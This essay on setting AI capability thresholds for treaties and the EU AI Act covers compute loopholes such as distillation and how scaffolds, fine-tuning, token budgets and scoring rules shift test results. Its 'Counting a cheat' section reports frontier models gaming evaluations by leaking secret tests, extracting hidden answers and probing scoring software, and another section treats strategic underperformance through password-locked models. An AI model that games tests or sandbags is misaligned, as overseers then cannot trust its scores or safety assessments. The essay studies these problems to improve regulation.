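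Raising the threshold would reduce the number, but it could also let dangerous models through. Training methods improve, so developers get more capability from the same compute each year. A rule meant to catch a fixed level of danger should therefore lower its threshold over time. If the rule is meant to single out the leading models, its threshold should rise as those models use more compute. The AI Act's threshold is meant to single out the leading models, while most treaty proposals aim at something closer to a fixed level of danger. Negotiators who copied the European figure would be copying a threshold whose purpose calls for raising it.

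Suppose the compute needed for a certain level of hacking skill halves every year. A skill that takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 after about 19 months, and new models could then have that skill without facing the presumption. The halving time is invented, but some capable models already fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24, as models that were near the frontier in late 2025.

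More training compute doesn't always mean a better model, even within one company. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, published in September 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Yet GPT-5 was the newer and generally more capable model. Epoch AI did not expect the decline in compute to continue, so the case is better evidence that ranking two models by compute can give the wrong order than that compute has stopped mattering.

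Distillation is another way to stay below the compute threshold. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent", and the student acquires some of the parent's abilities with much less compute. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count the compute that trained the parent. If the parent took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the student took 2 × 10^24, and generating private examples for the student took another 10^24, the student's total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

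The guidelines may close part of this gap. They treat later development by the same company as part of the original model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation when explaining why they define a model broadly. A student model trained by the same company might therefore share its parent's classification. The gap is clearest when a different company trains the student, perhaps on outputs it obtained as an ordinary customer. Counting the parent's compute would cover that student, but it would also cover tiny models that had learned very little from a large one.

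Training compute also leaves out whatever users add later, such as a better scaffold or far more inference compute on each task. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should include computing power used after training. Including it would be awkward because the developer can't know before release how much compute a determined user will add. The training figure is hard to dispute because it doesn't depend on anyone's effort, which is also why it can't show how much a user's effort would add.

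### Adding a test below the line

A two-way design tries to correct both kinds of error. Above the line, the developer can use tests to escape the rule. Below it, a regulator or another party can use tests to bring a model under the rule. A specimen clause, again with invented figures, might read:

> A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as over the capability threshold unless its developer shows otherwise in a test that meets the effort standard in Annex B. Any other model counts as over the threshold only if it scores at least 50% on a valid test, no matter who runs it. Before releasing a model trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, the developer must run the basic test in Annex A and report the result.

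The clause would produce these results:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Evidence | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 22% in a weak test | Yes |
| 3 × 10^25 | 33% in a test that meets Annex B | No |
| 3 × 10^24 | 30% in the basic test | No |
| 3 × 10^24 | 30% in the basic test, then 61% by an outside team | Yes |
| 5 × 10^23 | No test | No |

The large model's weak result and the smaller model's basic result are similar, but they have opposite consequences because the burden of proof is different. Under the clause, a model above the compute line is judged by what a reasonable effort would bring out, while a model below it is judged only by what somebody has demonstrated. Supporters can defend this difference if large models are much more likely to be dangerous and testing every small model to the higher standard would cost too much.

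The AI Act already has a version of the lower trigger, since the European Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact regardless of its training compute. But the Commission has to find out about the model first. On its reading, only compute figures can currently trigger the duty to notify, unless it adds other benchmarks. A company whose distilled model scored 61% in private would not have to report it on that ground. A treaty could require developers to report any such result, but this would give them a reason not to run the test. The specimen clause therefore makes a basic test compulsory in the range just below the line.

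Even so, a basic test will miss some models. The clause relies on outsiders to find them, and outsiders can fine-tune a model only if they have the weights or the developer lets them do it on its servers. The lower trigger would therefore work best for openly released models. But outsiders would catch those models only after release, which is too late, so governments that worry about open weights might want a lower line.

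### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that would use compute as an "initial filter" for mandatory audits. Public bodies such as national AI safety institutes would test every model above the compute threshold during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models, and the paper describes US and Chinese participation as necessary.

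The institutes would choose the line, decide how to calculate training compute and revise both when necessary, and they could add other measures. The proposals covered by the review differ by a factor of 10,000 on where to put the first regulatory line, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some add higher lines at which only an international laboratory, or nobody, may continue. The review also mentions a recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would keep up with better training methods but leave developers little time to plan.

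The proposed treaty would give public evaluators access to some or all of the model's inner workings, whereas the AI Act lets the developer start the argument with its own benchmark results. A company therefore couldn't escape the treaty's rule just by submitting a weak test, but it would still have a reason to withhold help, for instance by not telling the evaluators which scaffold works best. The institutes could require a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a set level, and reject any that left out such information.

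The proposal is less clear about whether development can continue when the evidence is inconclusive. It says that institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But it requires a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, so development could continue while they are unsure. Suppose an institute gets a model to 44% on the hacking tasks and suspects that better fine-tuning would take it past 50%. The first wording suggests that the developer should not continue, but the second doesn't require it to stop. Treaty drafters would have to choose between the two, since inconclusive results are likely to be common near the threshold.

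The draft superintelligence treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP regardless of test results, and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. The company with the translation model couldn't have trained it legally, however badly it performed at hacking. Companies would therefore gain nothing from weak testing, but the treaty would ban harmless models along with dangerous ones. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let the harmless ones continue, so it needs audits good enough to tell them apart, but the proposal doesn't specify how hard the institutes must try.

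## How prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning and scoring rules change the result

The choice between the five views matters more when the elicitation gap is large. If better testing usually adds two or three points, a fixed test will rarely mislead anyone, and a safety margin can be small. If it can add 40 points, a model may score far below a threshold in the official test while its users get results well above it. Researchers measured gaps of both sizes in 2026, even without giving the model a larger token budget or more attempts.

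### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and gets a higher score for using fewer actions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI launched it in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

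The two scaffolds differ in what they let the model remember. The Standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The headline figures are the best result from each scaffold, at different settings for how much the model reasons. At matching settings, the gap is between 36 and 81 points:

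| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. On the games that both scaffolds solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Computing power therefore doesn't explain the difference in scores.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it turned on these two features. The official scaffold had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest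 in its models scoring well, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard scaffold compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard scaffold. The fair comparison would have used Astra's Standard score of 62.7%.

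A capability threshold should use the 99.9% score. The adapter relies on documented features that any paying developer can switch on, so ordinary customers could get that score. The European code's rule about matching the expected setting would lead to the same choice. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but if a rule had set a threshold of 80% and named the Standard scaffold in its annex, Astra would have stayed below the threshold.

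The highest score can overstate a model's capability, because a scaffold can contain somebody else's solution. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The 97.1% mostly reflects the work of the person who built the scaffold. A rule could let testers design a scaffold for a type of task, such as breaking into web servers, but not for the particular tasks in the test. Attackers would also design scaffolds for a type of task, and one that works for only one type of attack may be all they need.

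More general scaffolds have also produced large gains on these games. The scaffold in *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives a coding agent a searchable log of everything that has happened, and the agent scores 18 points higher with the log than without it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5 with a scaffold based on that method, compared with 30.16% in the official test. But this is a vendor's own result, apparently on the 25 public games, while the official score comes from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Some of the 70-point difference may come from the public games being easier or more familiar.

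### Where one good scaffold is much like another

The choice of scaffold seems to matter much less on ordinary programming tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, normally measures time horizons with two of its own scaffolds. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before each step. Some people suspected that the developers' commercial scaffolds would do much better, so in February METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

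METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. When METR randomly resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. METR acknowledges that its set-up of both products was rough and that it didn't test the version of GPT-5 made for Codex.

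Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested whether swapping the scaffold changes a score more than rerunning the same test does, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. The control is needed because the scores from ten unchanged runs of one model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, can differ by up to six points. Liu and Han ran seven models with three scaffolds. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold typically changed the outcome on 13%, as did rerunning the test with the same one. On the other 445 tasks they could score, they ran four models and ruled out a difference between scaffolds of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons. Averaged over those four models, Claude Code differed by 0.2 points from mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and almost nothing else.

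Some of the benchmark's tasks may have leaked into training data, so Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, used private tasks and recent contest problems. Across 80 of these, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's own scaffold and 50.0% in a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. But on the 61 tasks from real codebases, Opus scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in the neutral one, and on the 19 contest problems it scored almost 24 points higher. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. If it holds, a regulator interested in one kind of task can't rely on an average over several kinds.

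*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on AI research and development, reports similar results. Three models kept the same ranking in all three scaffold settings, and scaffolds mostly affected how much a model's results varied between runs.

These four studies compare competent scaffolds with one another. In the hacking example, such a comparison would show whether another team's tools might give 46% or 50% instead of 48%. It would not measure the 13 points gained by moving from a bare prompt to tools, or the further gain from fine-tuning. The studies are encouraging for anyone writing a fixed test, because mini-SWE-agent's results suggest that a simple scaffold may be enough for programming tasks. They are much weaker evidence that a determined attacker could not get more out of the model.

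### What makes the difference large

Most of the large gaps seem to occur when the scaffold deprives the model of something it needs, as it did with memory on ARC-AGI-3. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) created a shortage of working space by limiting how much text a model could read at once to 20,480 tokens. One version of the scaffold kept the whole conversation and stopped when it no longer fitted. The other shortened old tool output and stepped in when the model kept repeating a failed command. The same model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. With a limit about 13 times as large, the two versions performed about equally.

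Liu and Han describe two similar cases. In the first, a model did 8 to 9 points worse in a scaffold called OpenCode, apparently because its answers hit a length limit and OpenCode did not let it continue them. In the second, from Zheng and colleagues (2026), one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A tester who had seen only the first score would have badly underestimated the model because of the incomplete connection.

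Testers can catch many of these faults by reading the transcripts to see whether the model ran out of tokens, lost its earlier reasoning or had its answers cut off. A treaty could require this check before any low score is accepted. The check would cost far less than worst-case testing.

Other gaps have less obvious causes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, the second split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third wrote a complete plan before starting. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6.

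The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs affected by a software defect. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the loop itself may not explain the whole difference. Since Starace subtracts the worst of three scores from the best, random variation alone would produce some gap. Even so, the study shows that a tester who checks only that a scaffold works well with one model could badly misjudge another.

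Small losses can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine aspects of a test each preserve 95% of a model's performance, only 63% remains (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). This assumes that the losses are independent, which they point out is a simplification. Better prompting may make up for a missing tool, for instance. But the calculation shows why a developer could defend every choice in a test and still get a result well below what the model can do.

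### Gains measured in training compute

Percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks, so some researchers express an improvement as an increase in training compute. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to get the same improvement without the technique. For example, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might score 40% alone and 55% with tools. If a similar model without tools needed 10^25 FLOP to score 55%, the tools have a compute-equivalent gain of five.

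Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues introduced this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They surveyed techniques such as prompting, tool use, scaffolds, choosing among several answers and fine-tuning on generated data. Most of these techniques improved benchmark performance more than using five times the training compute would have, and some more than using twenty times as much. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The AI Security Institute cites the same range of five to twenty times.

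A fivefold gain is a serious problem for a rule that presumes capability from training compute. The model in the example was trained with a fifth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but with tools it performs like a model trained at the threshold. With a 20-fold gain, a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would do the same.

Evaluators have good reason not to apply the 2023 figures directly to current models. Each figure holds for a particular benchmark, and the gains don't simply multiply when evaluators combine techniques. Developers have also since built several of the techniques into their models. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, adds little if the developer has already trained it to do so.

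The more recent studies report differences in percentage points. Starace cites a forecast by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), which gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Converting those 29 points into training compute requires knowing how fast scores on that benchmark rise as similar models get larger. Setting a compute threshold that allows for elicitation would require new estimates, because the old ones describe models that needed much more prompting.

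### What fine-tuning can recover

If fine-tuning fails to improve a model's score, testers don't know whether the model lacks the ability or the fine-tuning was too weak to bring it out. Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by hiding an ability they knew the model had.

Researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so a tester without the password saw only weak performance. They then fine-tuned the models without using the password. A few high-quality examples of the task were often enough to restore the full performance seen with the password. Fine-tuning on one task could also unlock other tasks, even some behind different passwords. When the researchers could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards better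 answers, still often worked.

This is encouraging for a rule that requires fine-tuning, since a modest effort could reveal an ability hidden in a simple way. But the researchers warned that the method may be unreliable without high-quality examples, which are likely to be missing when a model can do something better than any person. The password lock was also a defect that people added deliberately. A model that underperforms strategically, without being trained to, might be harder to unlock. Its testers would also have no known unlocked score to compare against, so they couldn't tell whether they had recovered its full ability.

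In 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. It wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make them. Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

The fine-tuned versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields. gpt-oss was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier substantially. Worst-case testing can therefore support a judgment that a model is acceptable, at least when the developer already accepts a stronger one. The conclusion about gpt-oss depends on OpenAI's judgment of o3 and on the methods its researchers had in 2025.

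Fine-tuning can also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the original models' scores varied far less. An outside team that receives a fine-tuned model therefore needs the matching scaffold, or it may wrongly conclude that the developer exaggerated.

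### Counting a cheat

After a model attempts a task, the tester still has to decide what counts as a success. This decision made a large difference when METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold.

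The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer and finding the length at which the curve falls to 50%. The figures vary so widely because there are few very long tasks, so changing the results of even a small number of them can move that point a long way. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

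If the dangerous level is 16 hours, as in the earlier safety-margin example, the first method puts GPT-5.6 Sol below it and the other two put it above. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research. That was reasonable, but the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, and a rival government might not accept them.

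Counting a cheat as a failure may understate what the model can do, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding the answer instead of producing it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A better rule would require testers to fix the fault that allowed the cheating and rerun the task, and to treat the result as unresolved until they have. METR suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so testers should keep the wording the same in the rerun.

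GPT-5.6 Sol was not unusual in trying. The AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its hacking tests, which ask models to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems. AISI, as the institute calls itself, reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each model did so:

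| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Without being told to, the models searched for solutions online, attacked systems outside the test or probed the scoring software. The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and it thinks the details of training matter a great deal. It regards the rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases. Asking the models afterwards didn't help much, since they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

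These rates are high enough to decide a close case, and they mean a score can overstate capability as well as understate it. Suppose a model passes 55 of 100 hacking tasks but cheated on ten of those 55. Without cheating, it would have scored between 45% and 55%, depending on how many of the ten it could have solved honestly, so it might not have crossed a 50% threshold.

Internet access can do the same without any clever exploit. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub, a code-sharing site, in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded the runs and cut off the connection. A treaty might keep internet access in a hacking test because attackers have it, but then the testers need tasks whose solutions aren't online.

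Even mundane scoring rules can count correct answers as failures. Arjmandi's test stopped a run after 20 minutes and then graded whatever the model had written. Of the 81 runs that reached the limit, 22 had already produced a correct solution, but the original plan would have counted all 81 as failures. METR found in February that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

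A scoring program can also give too high a result. METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of a set of programming tasks, but concluded that this overstated its ability. Code can pass the tests and still lack the documentation or quality a project needs to use it. That is a serious failure for a software company, but a criminal doesn't need well-documented attack code, so a rule about hacking should probably count code that passes the tests even if it is poorly documented.

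### Whether the gap is shrinking

Many people expect the elicitation gap to shrink as models improve, because a capable model can plan its work and recover from mistakes without an elaborate scaffold. If they are right, drafters could choose smaller safety margins for newer models and worry less about the exact wording of an annex.

Programming studies suggest that the scaffold matters less than the model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Liu and Han also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), who ran the same model in 35 successive releases of one scaffold and found no significant gain in its score. In another study, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that scores differed by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. By contrast,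 Gringras and Salahshoor describe METR's 2024 results as showing that elicitation mattered much more than the model version for certain tasks.

However, a benchmark can make the gap look smaller just by becoming too easy. On the larger set of SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% in all three scaffolds, so even a perfect scaffold could have raised its lowest score by only about seven points. An older model that scored 33% had far more room to improve.

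On harder or less familiar tasks, however, the evidence suggests that stronger models gain more from better scaffolds. In Starace's tests, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, at least when Starace left out the runs with the software defect. Starace had predicted before testing that the most capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points from better memory and the stronger GPT-6 Astra gained 37, although OpenAI measured the first gain on the public games and ARC Prize measured the second on unpublished ones. A scaffold that discards earlier plans may hurt a stronger model more, because more of its plans are useful.

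The gap between competent scaffolds has probably shrunk for familiar programming tasks, but there is little reason to think that the largest gaps have shrunk. The Astra result is a month old, and it came from careful testers using a scaffold they had chosen for fairness. A threshold for catastrophic harm has to work even for the model that testers misjudge most, so drafters shouldn't reduce their margins because the typical difference is now small.

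An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would need several generations of models from the same developers, including the weights or permission to fine-tune them, and several hundred new private tasks. Liu and Han estimate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time, but that with 45 tasks, even a 12-point difference would be missed about half the time. The tasks should range from easy to very hard, so that no generation scores close to 0% or 100%. Researchers would test each model separately with a bare prompt, a simple scaffold and its developer's own scaffold. An expert team would then spend the same number of days on each model, trying to improve its score by any method, including fine-tuning.

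The researchers would hold the token budget and number of attempts constant, repeat every run, and rerun any task on which a model cheated. They should compare the model generations by time horizon, since the same improvement adds fewer points near the top of a scale. If the expert team multiplied the horizon by six for the oldest models and by two for the newest, the gap would really be shrinking. The researchers could also include a few password-locked copies, whose abilities they had hidden themselves, without telling the team which ones. If the team failed to recover those abilities, a small gap for the other models would more likely reflect the team's limits than the models'.

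## How much computing power and how many attempts a test should allow

A tester can raise a model's score without changing the prompt, scaffold or weights by letting the model work longer or try again. This takes money but little skill, so attackers can easily do it too. Drafters of an agreement can also specify computing power and attempts as numbers, which is harder to do for the quality of a scaffold. But they have to choose the numbers, and in hacking tests the scores of recent models were still rising at the largest budgets testers tried.

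### What happened when AISI raised the budget

Most tests stop a model after a set number of tokens, turns or minutes. Until late 2025 the limit rarely affected the result, because models usually got stuck well before reaching it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular and published in March 2026, reports that newer models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on hacking tasks.

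AISI then ran the larger study, by McFadyen and colleagues, which covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The researchers raised the limit to between 5 million and 100 million tokens a run. Summaries of older turns (context compaction) and repeated submissions let the models use the extra tokens. On the five benchmarks outside hacking, models in only half the runs were told whether each answer was right.

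The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over six models. The last column compares one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget. A task counts as solved by the shorter runs if any of the ten solves it.

| Benchmark | Usual limit and raised limit (tokens) | Larger limit | Resubmitting | Ten short runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16M, 30M | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
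| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3M, 10M | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M, 10M | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5M | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000, 10M | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains overlap because models resubmit within the same token budget, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. The larger limit made little difference on the two software benchmarks because published tests already allow many millions of tokens. But when AISI raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, software results improved by about 25%, according to its research summary, *More compute, more capability*.

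On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. If so, a small token budget might be enough to test written advice about biology. But one medical benchmark is weak evidence for this, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that their scaffold or their grading could also explain why the scores levelled off.

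By contrast, on a set of 71 self-contained hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated the models' time horizons on these tasks, meaning the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If an agreement had set its threshold at eight hours, these models would have crossed it with the larger budget but not with the smaller one.

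The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, they would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one. A government that used the slower rate in the safety-margin formula would set its trigger too high.

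The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. In May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has added longer tasks since, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running trend so that it can compare new models with old ones. It also says that without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate their horizons. The limit makes sense for tracking a trend, but a threshold has to reflect what a user could do with the model now.

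Some evidence suggests that larger budgets don't always help much. In METR's experiment with Claude Code, METR quadrupled the budget and the result barely changed. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that higher token use did not lead to higher success rates in programming tasks, but this is weaker evidence because it compares the tokens that runs happened to use. A struggling model will often use more tokens, so the comparison doesn't show whether a higher limit would have helped it. The large gains may well be specific to certain kinds of task, including hacking.

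### Why long tasks are cut off first

The number of tokens a model needs grows with the time the task would take a person. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, regardless of model. The tokens needed rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent between roughly 0.7 and 1. This means a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five times as many tokens at an exponent of 0.7, and ten times as many at an exponent of 1. A model needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task, and billions for a week of work.

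Suppose a model needs 2 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human. Under a limit of 2.5 million, it has enough tokens for tasks of up to an hour and a quarter but can't finish longer ones, so its measured time horizon mostly reflects the limit. A much better model that uses tokens at the same rate would run out at the same point, and the test would hide most of the improvement.

AISI tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of them could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The sample clause given earlier for a fixed test allowed only 10 million tokens per attempt, so all of these models would have failed this task if the test had included it.

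Many short runs can't always replace one long run. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) found that the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies fairly little between runs on a logarithmic scale. If a task usually takes 30 million tokens, a hundred runs of 1 million will probably all fail. But a very long run eventually becomes a poor use of tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents often improve faster than repeated independent tries at first, but more slowly by the largest budgets. A rule could therefore fix the total budget and let testers choose how to divide it between runs.

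AISI found that on its hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raises a model's score by about the same number of percentage points. In its hypothetical example, a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would reach 50% at about 650 million tokens, 13 times the larger budget.

AISI's most expensive run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost less than $60. If cost rose in proportion to length, a run 13 times as long would cost less than $800. An attacker might need only one such run, but a tester who wanted five runs on each of 100 tasks would need 500, and these could cost up to $400,000. Attackers can therefore afford much longer runs than testers can, even when the testers have more money overall.

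### The mathematics of attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 3%, the chance of at least one success is 26% in ten attempts and 95% in 100. A model that fails on nearly every attempt is therefore quite likely to succeed for someone who can keep trying.

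The same formula shows the limits of what a tester can conclude from failure. A model with a 26% success rate would fail all ten of ten attempts about 5% of the time, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, ten failures are therefore compatible with any success rate up to about 26%. A user who made ten more attempts with a model at that upper limit would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

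| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if p = 3% | Highest p compatible with no success (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 26% |
| 30 | 60% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 95% | 3% |

As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on a model's success rate after k straight failures is about 3 divided by k, so a tester needs about 300 straight failures to show that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time.

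These calculations apply to one task at a time. A score of 3% on a whole benchmark could mean that the model has a 3% chance on every task, in which case ten attempts at each would raise the score to 26%. It could also mean that the model always solves 3% of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. Evaluators can't tell which is true if they run each task only once, so an agreement that accounts for attackers making many attempts has to require at least a few repeats of each task.

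### Recognising the attempt that worked

The formula counts a success even if nobody notices it. A user who can't tell good answers from bad ones has to pick at random, so if p is 3%, the chance of picking a good one stays at 3% however many answers the model produces.

Most of the answers that pass an imperfect check can still be wrong. Suppose a novice has 1,000 answers, 30 of them correct, and a check that accepts every correct answer but also 20% of the wrong ones. The check passes the 30 correct answers and 194 wrong ones, so an answer that passes is correct only about 13% of the time. If trying each answer takes weeks of laboratory work, the novice can't realistically try all 224.

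Models have the same difficulty with their own work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes how an agent can have a correct proof in its memory but submit a flawed revision. In AISI's study, McFadyen and colleagues normally credited a run if any of its submissions was right. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't.

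A test should give the model the feedback that a real user would have. In hacking tests, this usually means telling the model whether the break-in worked, because an attacker would know. In tests of laboratory protocols, it usually means giving the model no feedback, or only the opinion of someone as skilled as the expected user.

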